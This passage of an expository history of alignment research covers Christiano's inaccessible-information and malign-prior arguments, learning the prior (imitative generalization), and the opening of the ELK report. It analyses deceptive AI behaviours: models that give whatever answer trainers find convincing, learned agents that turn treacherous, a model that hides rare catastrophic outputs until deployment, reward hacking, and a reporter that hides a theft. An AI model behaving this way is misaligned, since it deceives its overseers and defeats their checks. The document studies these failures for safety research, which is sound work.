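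Christiano thought this would become a safety problem under three conditions. The first is that people care about inaccessible facts. Someone who cared only about living longer, and could measure it, might ask an AI which actions would extend their life. But people also want others to be happy, not only to smile at cameras, and they care about distant places and times. They want their moral conclusions to be correct, which is different from believing they are. Christiano doubted that anyone could find a measurable quantity that captures all of this.

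The next condition is that inaccessible facts give a competitive advantage. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by running trials and picking the option that scores better on some easily measured quantity. Because it would use up whatever it couldn't measure, its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would disappear, and its research would stall. He worried that people who had to rely on measurable substitutes would lose to AIs that could consider the whole situation, just as this company would lose to better-run rivals. Competitors could make things worse by hiding the downsides of a bad deal.

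Finally, some AIs must be able to use inaccessible facts to gain influence. This could happen if any long-term goal that benefits from influence is accessible. For example, a model trained to predict total reward over the next 50 minutes might generalize to predicting it over the next 50 years. Even without such clean generalization, Christiano thought that a model with the necessary knowledge and planning ability would probably still use them somehow when run far outside its training conditions.

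He regarded the last two cases as part of an asymmetry that works against people. To promote human flourishing, they need access to one particular quantity, but "danger just requires anything to be accessible", because a process can accidentally produce an AI with ambitions for any of a large number of quantities.

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the post and thought its main value was in comparing the performance of aligned and unaligned AIs. She considered two methods that Christiano took seriously. In debate, AIs argue before a human judge and learn what would convince the judge. In the version of iterated amplification that she discussed, a model learns to imitate what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for a given time. Both methods use this accessible information as a stand-in for what people want to know. Even if the stand-in is harmless, relying on it puts an aligned AI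 at a disadvantage, because a paperclip maximizer can apply all its knowledge directly to making paperclips.

Kosoy also added a reason for concern that Christiano had left out, which is that unaligned agents inside a model effectively have access to information that the people outside cannot access. This brings the June argument closer to the 2016 argument, in which agents inside a hypothesis can use what they know against the people who rely on it.

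Kosoy was more pessimistic than Christiano about a remedy. In her reading, he seemed to believe that a method for unlocking inaccessible information would solve the problem of competitiveness, the requirement that a safe system perform about as well as the unsafe one it replaces. She thought there was probably an unavoidable trade-off between safety and performance, so any such method would either allow a new kind of attack or reduce performance in a new way. She hoped for a period when aligned superhuman AIs exist and nobody has yet deployed an unaligned AI powerful enough to transform the world, which people could use to build defences. On this view, an aligned AI doesn't have to match its rivals forever, so some loss of performance would be tolerable.

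### Search or design

Christiano didn't see an obvious way forward, but he suggested several directions. One starts from the extra work that BAD does, which is to work out what is true and then use that to choose its output. Just reporting the truth would take less computation, so the hope is that penalizing computation would favor honest reporting. Christiano linked here to the two posts on whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive, so he was aware of Hubinger's counterexample. He worried about competitiveness, since a preference for simple models seems to be important for learning, and replacing it with a preference for models that need little computation might produce a system that performs worse.

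He also considered having each version of a model help to check the next, on the assumption that behaviour changes gradually during training. Another idea was to question two models that can't communicate and reward them for telling the same story, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest story to agree on, but he thought this was unlikely to work. He expected that keeping a model ignorant of how people train it would stop working as models became more capable. He was more hopeful about learning enough about a model's internal workings to tell honest answers from strategic ones. Nobody had a concrete proposal for doing this, but he knew of no clear obstacle.

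Two days later, Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) restated the problem with an example from astronomy. Flint imagined a world that had invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a neural network on a few hundred days of observations of the planets, and it predicts their positions accurately far into the future. The network's millions of weights presumably encode the law of gravity in some form, but nobody can read it from them. If people also train the network to describe what is going on, they can't check its description against the true law, because they don't know that law. They can reward descriptions only for being short and plausible, so the network may learn to produce such descriptions whether or not they are true.

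One reader objected to the assumption that the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. Ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky without any theory of gravity, and a network could do something similar. This is a serious objection to the example, because a model's accuracy shows that it has some way of predicting the data, but not that it contains the particular fact people hope to extract. Christiano's argument, however, depends only on the weaker premise that powerful models will have learned some important facts that nobody can check.

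Flint traced the problem to the usual procedure of machine learning, in which engineers define a large space of possible programs and a test, then search for a program that does well on the test. He pointed out that a factory would never make chopsticks this way, with one department turning out random shapes and another returning only a score for each. The procedure is useful because recognizing a good solution is often easier than designing one. It fails when engineers want honesty, because they can't recognize an honest model from its answers alone. Flint saw Christiano's argument as a strong case against relying on this kind of search, and he thought researchers should put more effort into designing AI systems from principles they understand.

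Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but search was far outperforming it in AI. He expected design to have better prospects once AI systems could do the designing, and said he would fall back on it if the problem of search began to look hopeless. Meanwhile, he saw his job as preparing for the worst case, in which people build powerful AI by search. Another commenter, who worked on an AI architecture with a hand-written learning algorithm, reported that all the problems of alignment, including this one, were still very hard in that setting. A well-understood learning algorithm can still learn things its designers don't understand. Flint accepted that even a carefully designed system would probably use search internally to explain its observations and make plans.

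### A better prior inside a worse one

The July post returned to priors. Every learning method favours some patterns over others before it sees any data, and this tendency acts as its prior. Christiano thought that neural networks have the "wrong" prior, which makes them need more data than they should and draw conclusions that people wouldn't endorse. He concluded that this was an alignment problem because a better prior can appear inside a worse one. The connection to alignment wasn't obvious to him at first, since aligned and unaligned AIs have the same handicap if everybody uses neural networks.

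Christiano pointed out that a person's real beliefs about the world can appear in a universal prior directly or indirectly. In a direct specification, a program describes the world and predicts the data from that description. In an indirect specification, a program sets up a different prior and then uses it to predict the data.

His example was a wasteful programming language much like the modified Python that Xu described later that year, with every character repeated ten times. A program can escape this language by starting with an interpreter for a better language and continuing in that one. Suppose an interpreter normally takes 1,000 characters, or 10,000 in the wasteful language. A program that normally takes 5,000 characters is then 50,000 characters long if written directly, but only 15,000 if it goes through the interpreter. With these invented figures, the indirect route is shorter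 for any program that normally takes more than about 1,111 characters. The wasteful language still defines a universal prior, and the error bound still holds, but most of the weight for complicated data goes to programs that escape the language as quickly as possible.

An interpreter has no goals, so the example is harmless by itself. But Christiano claimed that the best replacement for a universal prior will often be an agent. Choosing a program at random is a poor way to form expectations, even in a good programming language, and an intelligent being could do much better just by thinking. For instance, it could consider only hypotheses that explain why it exists and in which its actions matter, which would rule out the overwhelming majority of programs. The anthropic update of 2016 is reasoning of this kind. If describing such a being takes fewer bits than its better prior saves in describing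 the data, the universal prior will give more weight to the being's predictions than to those from a direct description of the world.

In the July post Christiano named two places where he had argued for this. One was the 2016 post on the universal prior. He found its argument "pretty convincing" but expected most readers to give up on it because Solomonoff induction is so strange. The other was *Inaccessible Information*, which he described as making the argument "in a much more realistic setting". He wrote that people who use a universal prior to answer informal questions in ordinary language are very likely to get an agent that reasons about how people use language. BAD fits this description because it answers a question by reasoning about the person who asked, whereas a direct specification would answer from a model of the world.

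The argument is easier to believe for neural networks in one respect, because it no longer depends on a claim about what happens in very simple universes. In the 2016 version, agents had to evolve in a simulated universe and guess which data some distant user would see. A trained network already contains knowledge of people and their reactions because this helps with prediction, and BAD only has to use it.

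The argument is looser when applied to neural networks, because the universal prior has an exact rule for weighing programs and neural network training doesn't. Christiano wrote that he was discussing the theoretical case to keep things simple, and that he thought his points applied equally well in practice. But he didn't derive the practical claim from the theoretical one, so Hubinger's earlier caution about real machine-learning systems still applied.

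Christiano saw two dangers in a prior that learns about the world through agents. The first, from the June post, concerns competition. A learned agent may predict well on questions whose answers can be checked but generalize badly to the questions people care about. An AI with a simpler goal might never need to answer those harder questions, so this failure would hurt aligned AIs more than their rivals.

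His other concern was treacherous behaviour, the learned-model version of the treacherous turn in the original argument. The simplest program that predicts well might have a goal unrelated to prediction and might do something catastrophic once nobody can check its answers. This concern goes further than BAD, whose only goal is a low loss. The June post therefore gives a realistic setting for the claim that learning will find agents indirectly, but the claim that those agents will turn on their users also assumes that some of them have goals of their own.

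Christiano was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice. He considered them "huge obstructions from a theoretical perspective" and thought there was a reasonable chance they would cause real trouble. Even if they didn't, he preferred an approach to alignment that would work however future AI systems turned out.

### The other origin of inaccessible information

The July post is the best evidence that the malign prior argument influenced later alignment research, because Christiano makes the connection explicit. He lists the 2016 post as related reading, summarizes its conclusion and gives that conclusion as one of his reasons for wanting a different prior.

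The evidence about the June post is more mixed, because Christiano also gave another reason for it. He told a reader that it was "part of the effort to pin down the hard cases for iterated amplification". In iterated amplification, people build a capable question-answering system by letting a person consult many copies of an AI and then training a new AI to match their combined output. Christiano said he hadn't become more pessimistic, and he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. But he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution, since a team of people and AI assistants would eventually run into knowledge that they could never produce. He suspected that the hard cases for amplification would be hard for other approaches too.

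He later traced these cases to *Towards formalizing universality*, the post in which he had defined ascription universality about a year and a half earlier. There he imagined a computation that searches through programs until it finds one that correctly answers a set of historical questions, then uses that program to answer new ones. In a case that is easy for the overseer, the program makes short deductions from a few axioms, for example that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An amplified team can work out how well the axioms explain the historical data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the deductions itself.

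The case becomes harder if the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. Its predictions depend on what Alice and Bob are like, but it contains no explicit description of people. To recover this information, the team would have to search for a hypothesis that connects the positions of atoms with facts about Alice and Bob, then test whether it explains what the team already knows about them. Christiano later asked a closely related question about what Alice is thinking.

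The two origins are therefore more closely related than they look. Both Solomonoff induction and the computation in the universality post pick a program because it predicted well in the past. Christiano had raised the same worry in 2018 about daemons that a search might select. But when he published the June post, its stated purpose was to clarify a difficulty for amplification, and he didn't identify it as a version of the 2016 argument until a month later. This is good evidence that he saw the two as the same problem by July. He might still have found the problem of inaccessible information without ever thinking about the universal prior, because his work on amplification gave him an independent reason to look for it.

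### Plan A

Christiano had considered many approaches that accept a bad prior and try to limit the damage. By July he was most excited about giving the system the right prior instead, so that no agent inside it could gain an advantage by having a better one. He called this "plan A".

If an agent inside a system can predict better than the system around it, learning will tend to shift influence toward that agent, and designers will always have to work against this tendency. The tendency disappears if the outer system already uses the best available prior, because an agent with a different prior can't predict better. Christiano saw this as one example of a general advantage of competitiveness. A system that performs worse than its alternatives is unstable because people, or the learning process itself, can easily slip into using something more efficient.

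He didn't expect a neural network to have a perfect prior, because any practical system has many layers of approximation and limited computing power. He asked only that the prior be as good as possible within those limits, judged by what people would endorse on reflection. If a network learns a new prior that predictably outperforms its original one, those limits can't explain why the original was worse, since the network reached the better prior under the same limits.

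Part of the case for this plan confused readers. Christiano had compared the universal prior's mistake to believing that the world is the dream of a rational agent. He wrote that this seems absurd because there is no reason to think such an agent would give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does. Several commenters took this as a claim about whether people live in a simulation. Christiano replied that he had wanted to set that question aside and perhaps shouldn't have brought it up. He was objecting to a particular argument and didn't mean that the hypothesis itself was absurd.

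A more direct objection was that indirect specifications might win even under the right prior. One commenter thought so for the original argument's reasons: locating people within the universe takes extra description, which the anthropic update lets agents elsewhere avoid. Christiano would presumably answer that the right prior makes the same update, which removes the advantage. But Taylor's counterexample to that answer, in which aliens build many copies of the inductor, doesn't depend on a difference between two priors, so a better prior would not prevent it. The counterexample requires civilizations with the resources and the motive to build all those copies, and it has much less force against BAD, whose advantage over M* is a shorter description.

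The Alignment Newsletter raised a different doubt, about whether anyone would need to build a system with humanlike priors. A network with a weak prior could perform better by developing an internal agent with a better one, and that agent might have the wrong goals. Researchers were already looking for ways to keep such agents from forming or misbehaving, and methods that succeeded might also deal with unsafe priors. The newsletter also warned that a system rewarded for generalizing as people do might still be seeking power and giving humanlike answers only as a means to it.

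Christiano's main question was whether anyone could find the right prior. People can't write down their own prior, and much of it is inaccessible in the sense he had defined in June. He thought the task looked plausible enough to focus on for the time being, and his best guess was to have people judge possible background assumptions about the world while a machine searched for the ones that best explained the data.

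## How was learning the prior meant to remove the problem?

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (July 2020) set out his method for carrying out plan A. The method is for datasets too large for anyone to read, so people would supply the prior and machines would read the data.

*Better priors as a safety problem*, the July post on "wrong" priors, connects learning the prior to the malign prior argument and lists *Learning the prior* as related reading. Christiano thought the method might resolve the issue described in *Inaccessible Information*. He considered that issue one of the largest conceptual obstacles left for amplification and debate.

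### The algorithm

Let D be a set of questions with known answers, such as forecasting questions from the last few years. Let D* be a set of new questions, such as questions about the next few years. The usual approach trains a neural network on D and then asks it about D*. Often several patterns fit D equally well but disagree about D*. Which one the network learns then depends on details of its training, such as which pattern the training procedure finds most easily. Christiano thought none of these details came close to reproducing what a person would ideally believe after learning from D.

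He began with two easy cases. If D and D* are both small and human-level forecasts are good enough, nobody needs machine learning, because a person can read all of D and then answer every question in D*.

In the second case, D* is too large to answer by hand, but a person can still read D. People answer a random sample of D*, a network learns to predict their answers, and the network then answers the rest. The questions it answers in use come from the same pool as the ones it trained on, so they are independent and identically distributed (IID). Networks are fairly dependable in this setting, and users can check by comparing the network's answers with human answers held back from training. People, rather than the network, make the risky step from the past to the future.

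One reader objected that the network predicting people's answers still has its own strange prior. Christiano replied that people can label as many random questions from D* as they like, and that the network's prior matters much less when the questions it is trained on and the questions it later answers come from the same pool.

The full method is for a D with perhaps billions of examples, when a person has time for only a few pages. Those pages are the background text Z. It might contain rules for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions and estimates of many quantities. People supply two kinds of judgment about it. Prior(Z) is how probable they find Z before seeing the data, and P(y|x, Z) is how probable they find answer y to question x if they take Z as given. The procedure has four steps:

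1. Propose a Z and ask people how plausible it is.
2. Show people Z together with single questions from D and D*, ask them for P(y|x, Z), and train a network f to predict what they say.
3. Use f to score Z on all of D, change Z to improve the score, and repeat the first two steps with the new Z. Call the best one Z*.
4. Use f to answer the questions in D* on the assumption that Z* is true.

The score in the third step is

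log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z), summed over every pair (x, y) in D

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the examples are independent given Z, a person who could read all of D would assign each Z a probability proportional to Prior(Z) times the product of P(y|x, Z) over every pair in D. The Z with the highest score is the one this person would find most probable. Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each infected person infects in an epidemic. The first term then penalizes Z by how far it departs from people's initial beliefs.

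### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the method with Christiano at OpenAI, renamed it and explained it more simply in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021). Barnes uses the example of people who want to sort photographs of dogs by breed but don't know all the breeds. Every husky in their labelled collection D is on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled collection D* are on grass.

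A network trained on D may learn that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule works on D but fails on photographs taken on grass. Even people who have never heard of huskies would think the word more likely to mean a kind of dog than a kind of background. In this example, Z is a set of written instructions for labelling the photographs.

The table compares two candidate instructions using invented base-2 logarithms. Each point is one bit, and the instruction whose total is closest to zero wins.

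| | "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | "A husky is any photograph with a white lower half" |
|---|---|---|
| log Prior(Z) | −15 | −40 |
| Fit to 100 photographs in D | −20 | −10 |
| **Total** | **−35** | **−50** |

The snow rule fits slightly better here because snow is easy to see even when the dog is blurred. People who follow it give the correct label a probability of about 93% on a typical photograph, compared with 87% for those who use the wolf description. But the wolf description has a 25-bit advantage in the prior and is still 15 bits ahead once fit is counted, and people who rely on it will recognize a husky on grass.

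With 1,000 photographs and the same accuracy, the totals become −215 and −140, so the snow rule scores higher. People's prior contributes a fixed number of bits, so enough data can outweigh it. A third text might explain that a husky looks like a wolf and that whoever took the photographs in D happened to find every husky on snow. If people gave this text a prior of −22 and it fitted D as well as the snow rule does, its total would be −122, higher than both. The method therefore depends on the search finding explanations that are plausible and accurate.

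Barnes presents imitative generalization as a remedy for the failure Christiano had illustrated with BAD, the model that gives whatever answer its trainers will find most convincing. The method has the network imitate people, but first gives those people the knowledge in Z*. If Z* contained everything a model could learn from D, the most convincing answer would usually be the best, and BAD would do little harm.

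The method also changes which hypotheses the prior would favor. In a comment on *Learning the prior*, a reader asked whether human-like versions of Z and f would work like the programming language of a universal prior. Christiano replied that the person, with AI assistance, is like the language, Z is like the program, and f is an efficient approximation of the result. The honest hypothesis in the 2016 argument would be much shorter in a language built from human concepts, and a hypothesis about simulated civilizations would start at a disadvantage because people would judge it far-fetched. This protection depends on what those people believe, though, and someone convinced by the 2016 argument might consider such civilizations quite likely.

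### Background texts too long to read

So far, the method can do no better than a person with a few pages of good notes. Christiano wanted it to be competitive, and he saw two obstacles. One was that searching for Z while training f might be much harder than training a network on D, because there is no simple way to improve a long text in small steps. He suggested having people propose or modify candidate texts and training a model to imitate them, so that the search could use the model's compact internal codes instead of the texts themselves. He considered this an interesting problem for machine-learning researchers and was fairly optimistic about it.

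He thought the other obstacle was a central philosophical issue. People who read a few pages about D would predict less well than people who had practised on D for years, and a network trained directly on D might predict better than either group. Z would therefore have to contain far more than anyone could read.

Christiano proposed having AI systems help people use Z. For example, Z might be a whole library of facts and rules of thumb. Two models would debate what to predict about x, assuming everything in the library was true, and each could quote short passages to support its case. The person judging the debate would read only those passages. With amplification, the person's AI assistants could consult different sections of Z.

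A Z of trillions of words is too long to write down, so Christiano proposed that another model, M_z, produce parts of it on request. In the simplest version, M_z receives the number i and returns the i-th word. He doubted that flat text would work and preferred a tree, in which each complex idea refers to slightly simpler ones until a person can read the simplest directly. If every idea referred to ten others, twelve steps could reach any of a trillion endpoints, and M_z would need to unpack only one step at a time.

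A reader pointed out that the debating models are themselves trained networks. If they learned to debate questions from D and then had to debate questions from D*, the method would again rely on a network to generalize from one set to the other. Christiano answered that engineers should avoid this by training separate debaters for the two sets or training the same debaters on both.

### The probability of a whole library

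People can probably say how plausible a single sentence about huskies is, but calculating the score requires the probability that everything in Z is true. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote about this difficulty in January 2021. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) contains his notes and a discussion.

Irving starts with four sentences that say in slightly different words that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and a fifth that says tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each is true with probability 0.9. The four husky sentences are true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is about 0.9. The tomato sentence is nearly independent of them, so the probability that all five are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

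A method that ignored these connections could badly underestimate Z's prior probability. If Z contained 1,000 paraphrases of the husky sentence and the method treated them as independent, it would calculate 0.9^1000 and penalize Z by about 152 bits, when the correct penalty is less than one bit. In the invented example above, a difference of only 25 bits in the prior decided which instructions won.

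Sorting the sentences into groups of paraphrases would not solve this. A model that generates text can often move gradually from one sentence to another through intermediate sentences, each closely related to its neighbours. If a chain runs from a sentence about huskies to one about tomatoes, the two ends are unrelated, but there is no clear place to divide them. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), an exposition written for the SERI MATS training program, points out that researchers had already built a language model that produced similar chains.

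People usually cope by basing an argument on a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. Irving hoped that something similar would work for Z. His n-way assumption was that the probability of the whole of Z can be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of n statements. He admitted that he didn't know how to calculate it.

Taken literally, the assumption is false, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. In one version, the three claims are that the roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Each claim has a probability of 1/2, and any two are true together with probability 1/4. All three are also true together with probability 1/4, since this happens when the roll is 1. If the third claim is instead that the roll is 2 or 3, the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but the three claims can never be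 true together. A dishonest debater could therefore quote correct probabilities for every pair and still mislead the judge about how likely all three claims are to be true together.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought ordinary debate might be enough. One debater says Z has a probability of 10^(−30), the product of 10^(−13) for the first half and 10^(−17) for the second half given the first. The other debater says the second figure should be 10^(−11). They keep dividing the part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence, and then a person decides.

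Irving replied that this seemed to assume that the final judgment depends on only one or two statements. Shah agreed that the probability of the last sentence depends on all the rest of Z, so the debaters would have to continue. But he saw this as a normal debate about a large document, and asked whether debates about ordinary questions wouldn't require any special assumption that this one did. Irving answered that people may be able to judge debates about some questions and not others. Neither of them could say what the debate about Z would look like, which he took as some evidence that a workable version might not exist, or would at least take work to find.

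Irving also explained that a probability for the whole of Z would add to debate a check for contradictions between answers to different questions. He borrowed an example from Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. In the example, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and higher minimum wages only if it responds weakly. An AI that recommends stimulus in one debate and higher minimum wages in another contradicts itself, but neither debate alone would reveal this. Evan Hubinger suggested getting part of this benefit by letting a debater point out that its opponent would have said something inconsistent when answering another question.

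Shah doubted that an approximate n-way assumption would remain safe as AI systems became better at finding arguments that exploit its errors. Irving thought that the errors might stay within limits that designers could allow for, however intelligent the system. But he also allowed that learning the prior might not work.

### Background knowledge in the form of network weights

Text may be the wrong form for Z even if people can assign it a probability. Barnes doubted that words could efficiently convey everything a vision model knows about images. She imagined a blind person labelling the dog photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to calculate the edges of shapes from individual pixels, and they would be enormously long.

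She suggested that Z could instead be a neural network with notes attached to its parts. A note might record that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears. The blind person could then run the network, see that it had detected pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat, and use those features to label the photograph. The search would improve the weights and the notes together.

The notes could be wrong. Someone could label the snow detector as a husky detector, and the network would perform just as well on D. Barnes hoped that people's prior would rule this out. If they saw that the supposed husky detector responded only to snow, not to ears or fur, they would judge the label implausible. She acknowledged that nobody knew what sort of notes would let a person understand a large network well enough to spot such errors.

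Christiano came to a similar view about a year after his original post. A reader had asked whether the method assumes that people can compress D into a short summary, as the laws of physics compress observations of the planets. Christiano thought this assumption was right, because a trained network's weights are already a compressed form of D and Z only has to compete with them. He expected Z to be about as large as the weights. But he conceded that a competitive Z would have to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", that making one people could reason with seemed really hard, and that the method might partly restate the original problem. He had also become less optimistic about using M_z to compress a much larger Z.

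Irving also thought weights were a likely endpoint. This would bring the method close to Microscope AI, a proposal associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In it, researchers train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without running the network to make decisions. Barnes noted that her version searches directly for knowledge people can understand, whereas Microscope AI extracts it from a trained network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether this difference would remain if Z had to be a set of weights, and whether researchers should work directly on interpretability instead.

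This concession considerably weakens the proposal, which was attractive because people would judge assumptions written in their own language. If the assumptions are billions of numbers, people first have to work out what the numbers mean, which is close to the problem of inaccessible information that the method was supposed to solve.

### Rare failures and malign learners

Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on the original post, questioned whether training and using a network on the same pool of questions makes it safe. Suppose people answer N questions for training and the network then answers 10N more. A network whose goal was to cause a catastrophe couldn't distinguish the training questions from the rest, but it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). It would then have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63%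 chance of giving at least one afterwards. Hubinger agreed that a deceptive model could survive in this way.

Christiano accepted that training on the right pool limits only the average error, and that engineers need some other way to prevent failures too rare to appear in training. He saw preventing these failures as the ordinary problem of making networks robust. One candidate is adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that make the network misbehave and train it on them. He argued that this wouldn't help without something like *Learning the prior*, because people wouldn't know which answers were bad. He later agreed that an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it.

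Separating the two problems, though reasonable, leaves an important part of the malign prior argument unanswered. A limit on average error, like the universal prior's error bound, doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is accurate. A network with its own goals could save its errors for the decision that mattered most, as the simulated civilizations did. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that real questions never come from one fixed pool. A model might learn to track the date, or to recognize when nobody can modify it any longer, and change its behavior accordingly.

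Another commenter, who had come to Christiano's post from an article about malign priors, raised a more basic objection, to which nobody in the thread replied. If the network doing the learning already has a malign prior, any agent that can manipulate it has a reason to corrupt the new prior too. The commenter could see only two defences. The learner might be too limited to hide a trap in Z, or people might have interpretability tools good enough to find one, though the agent would try to make Z look safe to those tools.

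Part of a reply comes from Christiano's answers to a different reader, who worried that f might secretly store facts about the world and leave Z almost empty. Christiano said that storing facts this way would not increase f's reward, because f is rewarded only for predicting what a person would say about x and Z, never for predicting the true answers in D. Z's only purpose is to help a person make predictions, so it should stay readable. An agent that wanted to plant a false belief would have to put it in a text that people read, rate for plausibility and use on individual questions.

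This is a real constraint when Z is a few pages long, but a much weaker one when Z is a library that people see only through debates, or a network whose notes they have to trust. The changes that would make the method competitive also give a malign learner more places to hide something.

### What became of the idea

Christiano was excited about the method in July 2020. He wrote that he no longer knew of an obstruction that would rule out amplification and debate as an approach to alignment, and that he was more optimistic than he had been a month earlier. But he warned that his post was far from a convincing argument that the method would work.

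Barnes was more cautious in April 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed her for AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes her as saying she didn't think they had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", though it seemed like the right sort of direction. The method later appeared as a candidate strategy in the report on eliciting latent knowledge. Most of the forum posts and comments that link to Barnes's explanation date from 2021 and 2022, and only a few are more recent.

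Irving wrote in a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior* that he still thought any tool for explaining a model's statistical knowledge to people would need some simplifying assumption. Safety would then depend either on that assumption being accurate enough or on a solution to eliciting latent knowledge that restricted the model to acting on what people could understand.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) tests something similar, although for a different purpose. It studies reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a system for reward, stores what the system learns in its weights. The researchers instead kept a language model's weights fixed and improved its written instructions. A second language model repeatedly looked at the first one's answers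 and scores and proposed better instructions, keeping the versions that scored best.

The researchers tried this in three settings with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the scoring rewarded the model for confirming the delusions of users who trusted AI advice uncritically, but not those of sceptical users. When the improved instructions caused frequent reward hacking, they contained a plain English description of the strategy in a significant majority of cases. Models trained by reinforcement learning to cheat at similar rates mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. After the researchers used a language model to remove the passages that described cheating from the instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the intended task improved.

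A commenter saw "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no other empirical work on the idea. The instructions play a role like that of Z, since the search scores a readable text by how well a reader performs with it. But the reader is a language model, and the score doesn't include people's judgment of plausibility. The experiment therefore shows that a search can express much of what it learns in words, but it doesn't test whether a human prior would lead the search to better explanations.

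Two of Biddulph and colleagues' results bear on the earlier objections. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, which fits Barnes's doubt that text can hold everything a network learns. Some instructions still caused cheating after editing had removed the explicit description of it. In the setting with the deluded users, a leftover suggestion to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm their beliefs. The researchers thought a careful human reader could probably catch such passages, at least in a document as short as a set of instructions.

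## How much of eliciting latent knowledge descends from the malign prior argument?

Learning the prior left an important difficulty unsolved, because people who received knowledge in a form like a network's weights would still have to interpret it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made a version of this difficulty a research problem of its own, which researchers call ELK. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded to work on the theory of alignment, published the report that December.

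Two of the three authors had already written about the malign prior. Christiano made the argument in 2016, and Mark Xu wrote the 2020 explanation of it. They knew the argument, but this doesn't show they used it.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The report's main example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The vault has a camera and many devices that people don't know how to operate well, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far to predict what the camera will show if the vault takes a given sequence of actions. People judge how good some of the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

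Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap the thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos look the same, so the search can't use them to pick out the plan that saves the diamond. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that faked the view from every one.

The predictor, however, must have some information that people lack. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because someone has covered the lens with a picture, the picture must play a part in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. ELK is the problem of training the reporter to answer with what the predictor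 knows. They give no formal definition of knowledge and rely instead on cases that nobody would dispute, such as a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of a theft but denies that the theft happened.

The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened. For example, a weak AI could run the vault for a while, since people would easily notice any tampering it tried. The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly about harder cases too.

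To show how this could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others, and probabilities for each variable given those it depends on. A person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

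One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond, then sets the person's variable to match. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

These reporters give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, which is true of every training example. If a thief fools the camera in a way no person could detect, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel any example, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

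### Propose a strategy, then break it

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats research on ELK as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter, including how the predictor works and how the dishonest reporter gets its answers. If the builder can't show that the situation is implausible, the strategy has failed and the builder has to find another.

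The authors chose this strict standard because a method that works for AI at about human level might fail soon afterwards, before anyone can replace it. They also thought it was efficient, since they could examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one by experiment.

Some strategies in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" try to improve the training data. For instance, AI assistants could help people learn more about the world before they label examples. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than producing an explanation people can follow. A future system that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. A predictor could then contain knowledge that even the best-informed people lack, and the reporter could still simulate those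 people.

Other strategies change which reporter training favors when several fit the data equally well. One penalizes complexity, which seems to favor the direct translator. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's net, whereas a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including the connections between its parts.

The breaker answers by making the predictor larger. The human simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on how people think. But the direct translator has to connect human concepts to an increasingly complicated model, and there is no obvious limit to how complex the translation could become.

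*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates this with the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Xu had used in 2020. In the ELK version, the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks. People think in terms of objects with familiar behaviour, such as a small object that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but the human simulator needs only people's expectations about how the objects behave.

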